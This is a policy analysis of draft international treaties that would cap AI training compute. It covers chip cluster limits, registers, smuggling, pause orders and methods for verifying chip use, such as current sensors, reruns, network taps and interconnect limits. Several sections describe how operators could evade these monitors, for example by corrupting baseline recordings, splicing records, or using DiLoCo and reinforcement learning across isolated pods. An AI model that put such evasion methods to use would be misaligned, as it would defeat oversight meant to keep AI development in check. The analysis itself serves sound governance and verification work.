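The technical body maintains the draft's list of approved techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. The list limits how much a developer can gain from a new algorithm. It also helps enforce the research ban, because an unfamiliar method in the code suggests that somebody has done forbidden research. A list of permitted techniques is more effective here than a list of prohibited ones, which could not include algorithms that haven't been invented yet.

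The draft contains no initial list and no criteria for adding methods to it. If the treaty took effect before the parties had agreed on a list, no run above 10²² would be lawful. Because each council member has a veto, either power could keep a harmless method off the list or block the removal of one that had proved more powerful than expected. The treaty should not allow vetoes on removals, because they can leave a dangerous method in use, whereas a veto on an addition can only slow AI development.

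It is also unclear how finely the list would divide techniques. Scher and colleagues define methods broadly enough to include how a program divides work between chips. Listing only "transformer" would admit hundreds of variants, some much more efficient than others, while specifying every setting would require an application for each bug fix. Two approved techniques might also work far better together than separately, and the draft does not restrict combinations.

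One workable approach would be to attach a reference program to each listed training method, let developers change its numerical settings freely, and require them to declare any other change. Inspectors could then compare a developer's code with the reference program instead of arguing about what counts as new. Developers with better private methods would have to reveal them to the technical body to get them listed, and many would probably use the public ones instead. That would slow progress, as the drafters intend, but it would also hold back new training methods meant to make models safer.

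### Pause orders

The technical body can pause a single run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe to resume. The power over classes is useful because a method that produced a surprising jump in one model's capabilities would probably do the same in others. But developers have no right to a hearing, a time limit or compensation. These protections matter more because the draft doesn't define what triggers a pause.

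Either power can stop a training run from starting, but a pause order is a decision of the technical body, which either power can veto. If a Chinese company's model showed alarming abilities halfway through training, China could veto the pause, and the draft does not let the American inspector withdraw an approval already given. The United States would therefore have less control once it had evidence of danger than it had before the run began. Allowing either government to withdraw its approval on stated grounds would correct this.

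The pause also applies only to training. The draft does not stop the developer from running, selling or publishing the model in its current state, which already has the abilities that caused the alarm. A pause order should freeze the checkpoints too, and keep them in the monitored facility until the technical body finishes its tests.

### Whether both powers should have to consent

The best argument for requiring both signatures is that the United States and China do not trust each other and trust an international agency little more. A licence from one government would not reassure the other. An agency's approval would do so only if the other government believed that nobody had bribed, pressured or misled the agency's staff. Under the MIRI draft, a government that wanted to disguise a dangerous run as a harmless one would have to deceive an inspector who works for its main rival and has strong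 reason to look closely. If Scher and colleagues are right that a single mistake could be fatal, a run that either side thinks unsafe should not go ahead.

The approval requirement goes well beyond the cited precedents. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the perimeter of a former missile plant and weigh the vehicles leaving it. They could not enter the site, let alone decide what the factory would make. Governments have often accepted inspection by a rival, but needing a rival's permission for ordinary industrial work would be a much larger concession. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the conditional treaty doubts that leading powers would give up their advantages even for a milder scheme, and compares them to the large economies that have resisted meaningful limits on carbon emissions.

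The requirement also applies the heaviest procedure to runs that pose little danger today. Scher and colleagues describe models trained with around 10²² operations as apparently harmless so far. A veto over thousands of small projects would create many opportunities for obstruction and espionage but improve safety only slightly.

A better arrangement would divide the range at about 10²³ operations, where a run costs roughly $70,000. Below that point, developers would report their runs to the technical body and, as in the book website's version, could start if they heard nothing for 30 days, provided they used approved techniques. Above it, both powers would have to consent, and could refuse only on the listed grounds. By the same rough ratio, only about 80 to 330 known models would have been above the dividing line by mid-2025. The line would have to fall along with the ceiling as algorithms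 improved.

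## Limits on chips

Inspectors can enforce a ceiling on training only if they know where the chips are, so some drafts also limit the chips. A treaty could cap the number of chips a state owns, the number anyone may keep together without monitoring, or the number made each year. It could also restrict who may receive them.

The MIRI draft contains the last three limits but lets a state own any number of AI chips if it keeps every large group of them in a facility it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body. Miotti sets no limit on chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime that would build on existing export controls.

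| What the treaty would limit | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a state owns | No limit | No limit |
| Chips kept together without monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | No limit, but states report "large concentrations" |
| Yearly production | Executive Council may set a cap | No limit |
| Sales and transfers | 14 days' notice and approval, with a presumption of denial for states outside the treaty | No rule |

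### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft requires states to bring every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate a chip's rating by multiplying its operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100's rating is 15,824 trillion, and any chip with that rating counts as one H100-equivalent.

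The rating makes it possible to calculate how long an unmonitored group would need for a forbidden run. If N H100-equivalents work on b-bit numbers at a fraction u of their rated speed, the time in seconds to perform T operations is

t = (T × b) ÷ (u × N × 1.58 × 10¹⁶)

The drafters estimate that 16 H100 equivalents, working on 8-bit numbers at half speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². People could therefore reach the approval threshold of 10²² on unmonitored chips, but reaching the ceiling of 10²⁴ would be impractical. ControlAI's licensing threshold for data centres, about 100 H100s, is much looser. An unlicensed centre just below it could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four months.

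The two-year figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, the shortest floating-point format the H100 supports. NVIDIA's newer B200 also supports 4-bit arithmetic. By NVIDIA's specifications, each B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so six stay below the limit. Sixteen H100 equivalents of such chips, running 4-bit arithmetic at half speed, would perform 10²² operations in under four days and 10²⁴ in one year. Most developers still train in 8 or 16 bits, so one year is close to a worst case for now.

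Halving the limit from 16 to eight H100 equivalents would restore the two years. *Article II*, the definitions section of the annotated text on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, notes that the book calls a limit of eight clearly safe. But MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, so a limit of eight would bring many of those labs under monitoring.

Rating each chip by the most operations per second it can perform in any format would be more exact, since the training ceiling counts every operation in full. It would also remove an ambiguity in the unit, which the draft expresses both as a 16-bit speed and as a rating with no specified number format. For example, a chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 4,000 trillion at 4 bits counts as half an H100 by its 16-bit speed but as a whole one by its 4-bit rating. A company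 could keep 31 of these chips unmonitored under the first measure and only 15 under the second.

### Memory and location

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to split a training run among many small groups of chips. The version on the book's website doesn't have this limit. It matters for chips like NVIDIA's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Nine H200s hold 1,269 gigabytes and ten hold 1,410, so it takes ten to make a covered cluster, even though ten H200s are only as fast as ten H100s.

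The memory limit could also cover some desktop computers. In 2025 Apple began selling one with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, shared between its main and graphics processors. Three of them hold 1,536 gigabytes, but their combined speed is a small fraction of one H100's. They would be a covered cluster if shared memory counts as "accelerator memory" and Apple's processor counts as an AI chip. The drafters could exclude such computers by applying the memory limit only to groups above a modest combined speed, such as four H100 equivalents.

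The draft counts chips together if they are physically co-located, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". One of its examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. If three small companies each rented space for one such server in the same data centre, the servers would together be a covered cluster, even if they were not connected. This is sensible because someone could connect them quickly. The treaty should make the landlord responsible for registering them, since the tenants may not know about each other.

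The draft could also cover consumer computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 H100-equivalents equal 48 to 160 of them, which a gaming arena could have in one hall. Far more home computers are "networked to perform workloads together" when volunteers lend them to scientific projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins. Read literally, the draft would require all these computers to be moved into declared facilities if their graphics cards are AI chips.

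Article V also doesn't cover groups of chips with a capacity of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, such as two servers with eight H100s each. Its first paragraph requires states to declare groups with more than 16, and its second lets groups with less than 16 remain outside. The second paragraph should apply to groups with 16 or less.

### "Designed primarily" and "reasonable efforts"

The draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", then adds that the term "may also include" hardware that people can effectively repurpose. A gaming graphics card is a hard case because its maker designed it mainly for games, but hobbyists use it to train small models. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the card counts. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and others, and they intend to cover any group of chips that exceeds the speed limit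 and could be configured for AI. Under that approach, "primarily" has almost no effect, and the gaming arena is a covered cluster.

They leave a more precise definition to an annex. One candidate is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that they list among the features that identify current AI chips. Gaming cards use a different kind of memory, so this test would exclude the arena. But it would also exclude the main products of the AI chip companies Cerebras and Groq, which keep their memory on the processor itself. The annex could cover any chip that has high-bandwidth memory or exceeds a speed set above what gaming cards reach.

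States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and accumulation so that they notice when someone assembles a covered cluster. One government might license every dealer while another reviewed customs statistics once a year, and both could claim to have complied. The drafters' notes suggest monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent, but the article sets no threshold. A government that only asked dealers to report sales of more than 16 chips would miss a buyer who bought eight from each of four dealers.

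The standard also conflicts with the article's opening, under which each state "ensures" that every covered cluster is in a declared facility. If a smuggler assembles 20 chips in a warehouse, the state has violated the first paragraph no matter how hard it tried to prevent this, but it may have satisfied the second. The drafters should choose one standard. A duty to report every buyer whose purchases exceed eight equivalents in a year would be easier to check than either standard.

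Miotti's wording is much vaguer. He defines advanced hardware as "powerful" chips that can be used to build a system above 10²¹ operations. One H100 running at half speed with 8-bit operations could reach that figure in about 12 days, and a consumer computer could reach it in one to four months. Both would take four times as long if a treaty body converted the operations to 32 bits. Almost any modern graphics card therefore qualifies, unless "powerful" excludes it. He gives no number for "large concentrations", so a state could report its ten biggest data centres and claim that the rest were not large. States would "recognize" that the reporting procedure must allow for the detection of undeclared facilities, but would not promise to do anything about it.

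### Registers, smuggled chips and small sites

States must also give the technical body a register by the 120-day deadline for moving their covered clusters into declared facilities. The register lists the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and states update it at least every 90 days. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* recommends a similar international registry of AI chips, and Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* points out that a registry could build on existing supply-chain practices.

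A register is useful only if it is complete, which depends on how small a group of chips the authorities can find. The appendix by Scher and colleagues sets out a timetable based on group size. The training times in the table assume 8-bit numbers and half speed.

| H100-equivalents in the group | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering the group |
|---|---|---|---|
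| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The timetable allows two years to find groups of between 16 and 100 chips, which contradicts the 120-day deadline in Article V. If the timetable is realistic, many states would be in breach as soon as the deadline passed. The timetable also leaves time for a forbidden run, since a group of 99 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 118 days and the authorities might not find it until the second year.

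The article should set separate deadlines for each size. Scher and colleagues consider a staged approach but worry that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Freezing all chip movements from the first day, whatever the registration deadline, could reduce that risk.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on verifying AI agreements, argues that large-scale AI development is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs physical sites. This is convincing for large data centres. The chips in a centre with 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect such a site from its substations and heat. They propose inspecting places that could disguise a data centre's power use, such as aluminium smelters.

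Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether groups of 1,000 chips could be found. For groups of 100 or fewer, they rely more on buying chips from their owners, monitoring the black market, and having police pose as dealers. Foreign inspectors could hardly run such stings in another country, so they would depend more on sales records and informants.

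Smuggled chips make the sales records unreliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Outsiders know too little to narrow this tenfold range. *Compute Policy*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, also describes a report that catalogues evidence of substantial smuggling into China. Even 100,000 H100s would be enough for 6,250 groups of 16, or for one data centre that could pass the ceiling in under three hours.

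The owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to stay off a register that American officials can read, since the sales broke American export rules. Article V doesn't promise them an amnesty, but it should, at least for chips they declare by the deadline. China would also have to open the records of its own chip industry, which Scher and colleagues describe as emerging.

Even a complete register would not detect new clusters. Someone could gather 1,000 loose chips after one quarterly update, perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days and disperse the chips before the next one.

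### National totals and production

The MIRI draft differs here from START I, the 1991 treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for several of the draft's articles. START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. A similar limit on each country's chips would force the United States and China to negotiate a ratio, and neither would easily accept the smaller share.

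The United States tried to impose national totals on other countries. Its AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule, would have limited most countries in its middle tier to importing about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the objective was to keep those countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ operations. Yet 50,000 H100s in one place, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would complete a training run of that size in about 23 days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

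A limit on each state's total chips would add little to MIRI's draft. By the same formula, the limit could be no higher than about 3,200 H100s if a run of 10²⁶ operations is to take at least a year. At an estimated two operations per parameter per token, that many chips running a trillion-parameter model at half speed would produce at most about 400 tokens, or 300 words, a day for each American. A limit low enough to prevent a quick run would therefore end most use of today's AI. A higher limit would prevent very little, so the draft is right to rely on monitoring.

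A cap on chip production would stop a state from building up a large surplus before it left the treaty. Under Article VI, the Executive Council "may" limit yearly production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion". The article gives no number, so production would stay unlimited until the United States and China agreed on one. A default limit that applied unless they agreed on another would be safer.

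The draft also doesn't specify whether the cap would count chips or computing speed. If a country had a million H100s and replaced a fifth of them each year with the same number of B200s, it would still have a million chips after five years, but their total speed would equal that of about 2.5 million H100s. The cap should count H100-equivalents.

Enforcing a production cap would be much easier than finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. According to Asterisk, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide can make advanced AI chips. Under the draft, a plant that the technical body cannot monitor must stop making these chips.

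### Transfers

Article VI restricts sales of AI chips and the equipment that makes them. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval. Equipment sales between members need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a factory can supply chips for many years after its owner's government leaves the treaty. Sales of either to non-members have a presumption of denial.

The main sentence of Article VI contains a serious drafting error. It provides that "no Party sells or transfers" these goods without authorisation, but the parties are states, and private companies such as NVIDIA sell nearly all the chips. The drafters clearly mean to cover these companies, so Article VI needs the phrase used in Article IV, which forbids states to permit training violations by "any entity" in their jurisdiction.

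The rules on small transfers are too strict. Article V requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", including domestic ones, with no minimum size. If gaming cards count as AI chips, a student who sold one to a neighbour would need international approval. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that they decided against registering every sale, so they should limit the rule to chips in covered clusters and to sales above one H100-equivalent.

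The draft also requires authorisation before ordinary advanced chips go to non-members. It defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a standard that chipmakers reached around 2011. Nearly every smartphone contains such a chip. The technical body would have to track each phone that a member exported to a non-member, unless it issued a general permit for finished consumer goods.

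Taiwan presents the largest problem. It makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join a China-led treaty as a state. If it counted as a non-member, its factories would face a presumption of denial for the machines they need, and production would suffer even if Taiwan accepted every inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could formally declare itself bound, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text should add that any territory that accepts inspection on these terms counts as a member for the purposes of Articles V and VI.

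In a forum post, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could hold back countries that stay outside. The draft denies non-members chips but lets them rent computing power in member states, where the technical body would monitor the chips. That is a reasonable compromise while there are few members, because it gives outsiders a lawful way to use AI and less reason to build their own factories.

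### Watching chips or destroying them

Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing AI chips and shutting down production, mainly because doing so would lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to break the treaty. They estimate that a state without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. If chips remain, a state with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The draft's dispute procedure gives a state five days to answer an inquiry, so almost half of those 12 days could pass before it had to respond.

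The drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use. They acknowledge that this may not be the best balance. Destroying the chips would also be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a million chips cost $31 billion, and the US Constitution would probably require the government to compensate American owners.

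Another argument for keeping the chips, which Scher and colleagues do not make, is that owners have a reason to hide chips they expect to lose and to declare chips they may go on using. Destroying chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. If every state destroyed its declared stock, a country that kept 100,000 smuggled H100s would have the most computing power in the world.

The strongest objection to keeping these limits is that the register tells each government where its rival's data centres are. Scher and colleagues write that bringing chips together makes them easier to "disable" if a state persists in breaking the treaty. *Article V* of *If Anyone Builds It* uses "destroy" in the corresponding sentence. A defence ministry that read either version might refuse to list military computers. START I dealt with a similar concern by keeping coordinates and site diagrams in a classified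 annex, and the AI register should be confidential too.

Better chips may eventually make it unnecessary to concentrate chips. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that secure on-chip controls, which would allow remote monitoring, need two to five years of development. Until then, the treaty could keep enough chips under monitoring to run permitted models and take the rest out of use. Article VII already requires owners to switch off chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. A government that expelled the inspectors could switch those chips back on within hours, so it would be safer to move surplus chips to a third country. That would lengthen breakout time without destroying the chips, and the parties could return them if the treaty ended by agreement.

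## Telling forbidden training from permitted use

A data centre full of H100s can train a banned model one week and answer customers' questions with a permitted one the next. Inspectors can work out the centre's capacity from a register of its chips, but to enforce a compute ceiling they also need to find out how the chips were used.

Running a model takes a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which changes the chips' pattern of power use. Large-scale training also spreads copies of the model over many chips, and the copies have to combine their adjustments after every step, whereas copies that only answer questions don't need to exchange anything.

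Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use in declared facilities. It lists six methods, and the Coalition Technical Body may add others.

| Method | What it could show about a run's total FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|
| In-person inspectors | The number of chips and how long they were on, which gives a maximum | The true total can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of the maximum |
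| Tamper-proof cameras | Whether anyone moved chips, cables or meters | Gives no total |
| Power, heat and network readings | Whether training took place, and a rough total | Large for the total, small for the presence of training in early trials |
| Devices on the chip | A signed record of the work done | Very small unless somebody breaks the security |
| Declared workloads | An exact total, according to the operator | Depends on the operator's honesty |
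| Reruns of declared work | Whether samples of the declared work are genuine | Miss anything undeclared |

A chip looks the same on camera whether or not it is training, although inspectors and cameras have good precedents in nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

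### From chip-hours to operations

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, surveyed ways of checking such rules and interviewed 18 experts. They found no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even with a power meter, because the power it draws also depends on numerical precision, traffic to and from memory, clock speed and cooling. The same power reading could therefore correspond to one amount of computation if the chip was training a model and a different amount if it was running one.

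Their alternative is compute accounting, in which inspectors check whether the declared work explains all the time the chips were on. The declared work explains

H = W ÷ (S × e)

chip-hours, where W is the number of declared operations, S is a chip's peak speed in operations per hour, and e is the share of that speed the inspectors think achievable.

Suppose a centre keeps 1,000 H100s on for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declares 10²⁴ operations of inference on 16-bit numbers. If inspectors assume that the chips reached 50% of peak speed, the declared work accounts for 561,000 chip-hours. The remaining 159,000 would be enough for another 2.8 × 10²³ operations. If inspectors assume 40%, only about 19,000 chip-hours remain unexplained.

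Inspectors should assume a high percentage, because otherwise an operator with better software could hide its spare capacity. But an honest operator with slower software would then look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the assumed speed, perhaps with compensation. Locking the chips to one number format, which Article VII allows, would also remove the twofold uncertainty over whether they are doing 8-bit or 16-bit work.

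Even an excellent account would be too coarse for a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If it missed 1% of the capacity in a centre with 100,000 H100s, those 1,000 chips could reach the ceiling in 12 days. Baker and colleagues recommend methods that observe chips from outside mainly where a small undeclared share is not a major concern. They designed their proposals for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Running 2,000 H100s for two months, on 8-bit numbers at half speed, would perform about ten times as many operations as the ceiling allows.

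### Signs of training in the current

Detecting whether any training took place is easier. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method on one NVIDIA H200. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a small language model or trained one. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the permitted work and used it to flag anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating.

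The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training, for example by running it beside inference. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work, and an operator could corrupt them by training a model while inspectors recorded. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still flagged undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with undisguised training would have found nothing wrong.

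Kimpson tested the detector on a single chip with a model of 168 million parameters, and did not test it against an operator who adapts to it. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 raised a false alarm once every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, which a large training run should cause. An alarm also shows only that training happened, not how many operations it took.

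Kimpson also reports two other 2026 trials, whose detectors learned from examples of both training and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using performance data from nine types of chip. Both detectors did worse against diluted low-rank adaptation, a light kind of fine-tuning that the operator had disguised. Rahman and Tajdari's caught only 43% of it, and Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48% to 88%. Adding a test for each parameter update raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to at least 98%.

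*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training hidden in a workload declared as inference. In synchronous training, copies of the model combine their adjustments at every step, so the result may not hold for training methods that rarely combine them.

### Reruns, taps and on-chip records

A declaration gives an exact total, which inspectors can test by repeating parts of the work on chips they trust. For training, they pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and check whether the declared code and data lead from one to the next. If a share f of the segments between checkpoints is false, k random reruns have a (1 − f)ᵏ chance of missing every false one. If 1% of segments are false, 300 reruns have about a 5% chance of missing them all.

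This sampling would miss some frauds. An operator could join records of different runs, so that discrepancies appear only at the few points where the records meet. To account for chip-hours spent on hidden training, it could also overstate how often it repeated a calculation, or declare code full of calculations it never performed. Baker and colleagues consider unused code the hardest of these inflated claims to counter.

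Reruns also cannot detect undeclared work, but network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or servers, could help detect it. A tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only random samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to prove from the samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

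Some researchers therefore propose checks at the level of the cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes "digital perimeters" that commit the operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on this idea and describes a way to monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world.

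*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a system that owners could quickly fit to existing data centres. It combines network taps with reruns of random samples, and according to the paper, the evidence could show which hardware performed each forward pass and when. The companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya asks whether optical signals would stay strong enough after a tap splits them and whether factories could make suitable taps at scale.

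Devices on the chip could tell forbidden training from permitted use with the least error. The chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a record of every job and keep a count so that nobody could delete a record. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

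### Limiting the links between chips

Article VII also lets the technical body restrict the connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not train large ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. Manufacturers could build fixed groups of chips, called pods, with fast links within each pod and slow links to chips outside it, or regulators could set an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect.

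Training requires far more network traffic than answering questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each copy of the model would have to send about 1.3 terabytes of adjustments after every training step, or roughly 130 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A pod of 72 chips that only answers questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for the text, around a hundred thousand times less.

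They also tested a limit on traffic between two linked computers with two A100 chips each. Training sent one to three gigabytes a second, while answering text questions averaged about ten kilobytes a second and image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes. They therefore propose a limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds this limit, and any exception for loading would need care because an operator could use it to move newly trained parameters.

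Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried DiLoCo, a method in which each computer trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. It cut the traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, sending the data would take about 28 hours instead of 116 days. They conclude that the limit holds up against DiLoCo, but a 28-hour delay would do little to hinder the training of a small model. The limit works far better against large models, since a single exchange for one the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take over 15 days.

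However, a limit on links does not stop training inside a pod. Large models need dozens of chips to run, sometimes more than a hundred, so pods can't be very small. At half speed on 8-bit numbers, a pod of 72 H100s could reach the post-training ceiling of 10²³ operations in 16 days and the main ceiling of 10²⁴ in about five months. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than 40 years. Link limits would therefore suit a much higher ceiling than the one in the MIRI draft. Enforcing the MIRI ceiling would also require current sensors inside each pod.

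### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens this shortcut because much of the work is inference. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, as in the earlier example of synthetic data, generation accounts for about 77% of the operations. An operator could generate the tokens on isolated pods and train on a single pod. For a run of 10²³ operations, the training part would take a pod of 72 H100s less than four days.

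The pods would exchange mostly text, which fits easily within the limit. Sending out updated parameters would be slow for a large model, but low-rank adaptation changes only a small set of added parameters. Cameras and inspectors would also have to stop anyone from carrying the updates between pods on a disk.

Reinforcement learning would also distort measurements of total training compute. A monitor that recognises training might register only the updates, and counting only those would understate the total by a factor of more than four. Reruns become less reliable too. Baker and colleagues consider randomly ordered training data a powerful defence against forged records, but nobody can fix the order in advance when the model generates its data as it learns. Kimpson's trial did not include reinforcement learning, so that is an obvious next test.

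### Switching the chips off

If the technical body finds that current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that chips are not doing prohibited work, the chips' owner must switch them off, and inspectors continually check that they stay off. This is the strongest clause in Article VII, because nobody has to prove that a forbidden run took place, and inspectors can easily confirm with a power meter that a chip is off.

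The word "sufficient" is a weakness because, read strictly, it might force most large data centres to close on the first day. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that, until the technology matures, chips will need to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. At $2.50 per chip-hour, idling a million H100s would cost $60 million a day in lost rent, so governments would press the technical body to accept weaker evidence.

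The draft should replace the phrase with a performance test. For example, a team could try to hide runs of 10²⁴ operations at a site, and the methods would pass if inspectors caught 95% of them before they finished.

The clause also needs protection from vetoes. As with pause orders, China could probably block an order to switch off a Chinese data centre. A safer rule would have the order take effect at once and stand unless the whole Executive Council agreed to lift it. Article VII also mentions devices that would let the council disable chips remotely. The council acts by consensus, which would prevent either power from using the devices to sabotage the other, but also from using them against a cheating member.

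### Sensitive military sites

The technical body may use a lighter regime for data centres that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues want to reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies, which use some large computers for work unrelated to AI. They admit that other countries might find the lighter regime unfair.

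The greater problem is that a government planning a forbidden training run would probably choose a sensitive site. Automated checks are also the least mature kind, and most of them need someone to confirm that the operator has not bypassed a sensor. The switch-off clause makes no exception for sensitive sites, and the draft should state this explicitly. It could also cap the number of AI chips at each sensitive site.

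*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests protecting secret data by having inspectors record a model's chip activity while it answers harmless questions, then compare that recording with readings from secret work. This could work because a model produces much the same chip activity whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely, since a small amount of hidden training was enough to corrupt Kimpson's recording.

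### Verification in the Miotti draft

Miotti lists no methods for checking how chips are used. States only "recognize" that self-reporting must allow verification of how declared hardware is used, and that independent evaluators need a protocol for investigating within the states' borders. States promise only to negotiate this protocol in good faith, as they do for the planned agency, and neither negotiation has a deadline.

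The ceiling would bind states as soon as the treaty took effect, but until the negotiations succeeded, no outsider would have a right to enter a data centre, read a meter or rerun a calculation. Miotti's approach avoids locking immature methods into a treaty. Scher and colleagues also avoid this, by letting the technical body change the methods, but they grant access immediately.

Miotti's rules would also need more verification than theirs, because he bans using models above the ceiling as well as training them. Inspectors would have to find out which model a chip was running, so a current sensor that can only tell training from inference would not be enough. The draft should at least give evaluators access from the day the ceiling takes effect, and require states to switch off any large group of chips that the evaluators cannot examine.

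## Exceptions for approved uses and joint international projects

Inspectors who find a training run above the ceiling also need to know whether it was authorised. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body authorise such runs for particular uses. Other proposals would reserve them for one international laboratory, or allow none.

| Text | Exception to its ceiling | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
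| Scher and colleagues | Runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses | The Coalition Technical Body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Its Director-General considers the use safe |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Advanced development inside one consortium | The consortium | Its models must be "provably safe" before it scales up |
| Bilge's 2023 treaty, according to Scholefield and colleagues | Runs above 10²³ FLOP in a Joint AI Safety Laboratory | The treaty itself | The run stays below a second, higher ceiling |
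| Miotti | None | Nobody | None |
| Aguirre | None | Nobody | None |

The four fixed ceilings in *How to Catch a GPU* range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Developers will ask for far more exceptions under the lowest ceiling than under the highest.

### MIRI's approved uses

Article IV of the MIRI draft exempts three named kinds of activity and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". The Director-General's judgment of safety is the only test for an exemption, and it may not apply to the three named kinds. A developer of medical software could argue that the draft already treats medical technology as safe, so the Director-General need only confirm that the software is medical.

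The article also bases its exemption on the activity, although the danger comes from the model. A company could therefore train a general chatbot, sell it to hospitals and call it medical technology. The article sets no upper limit on the size of an exempt training run, and it does not require permissions to expire or be published.

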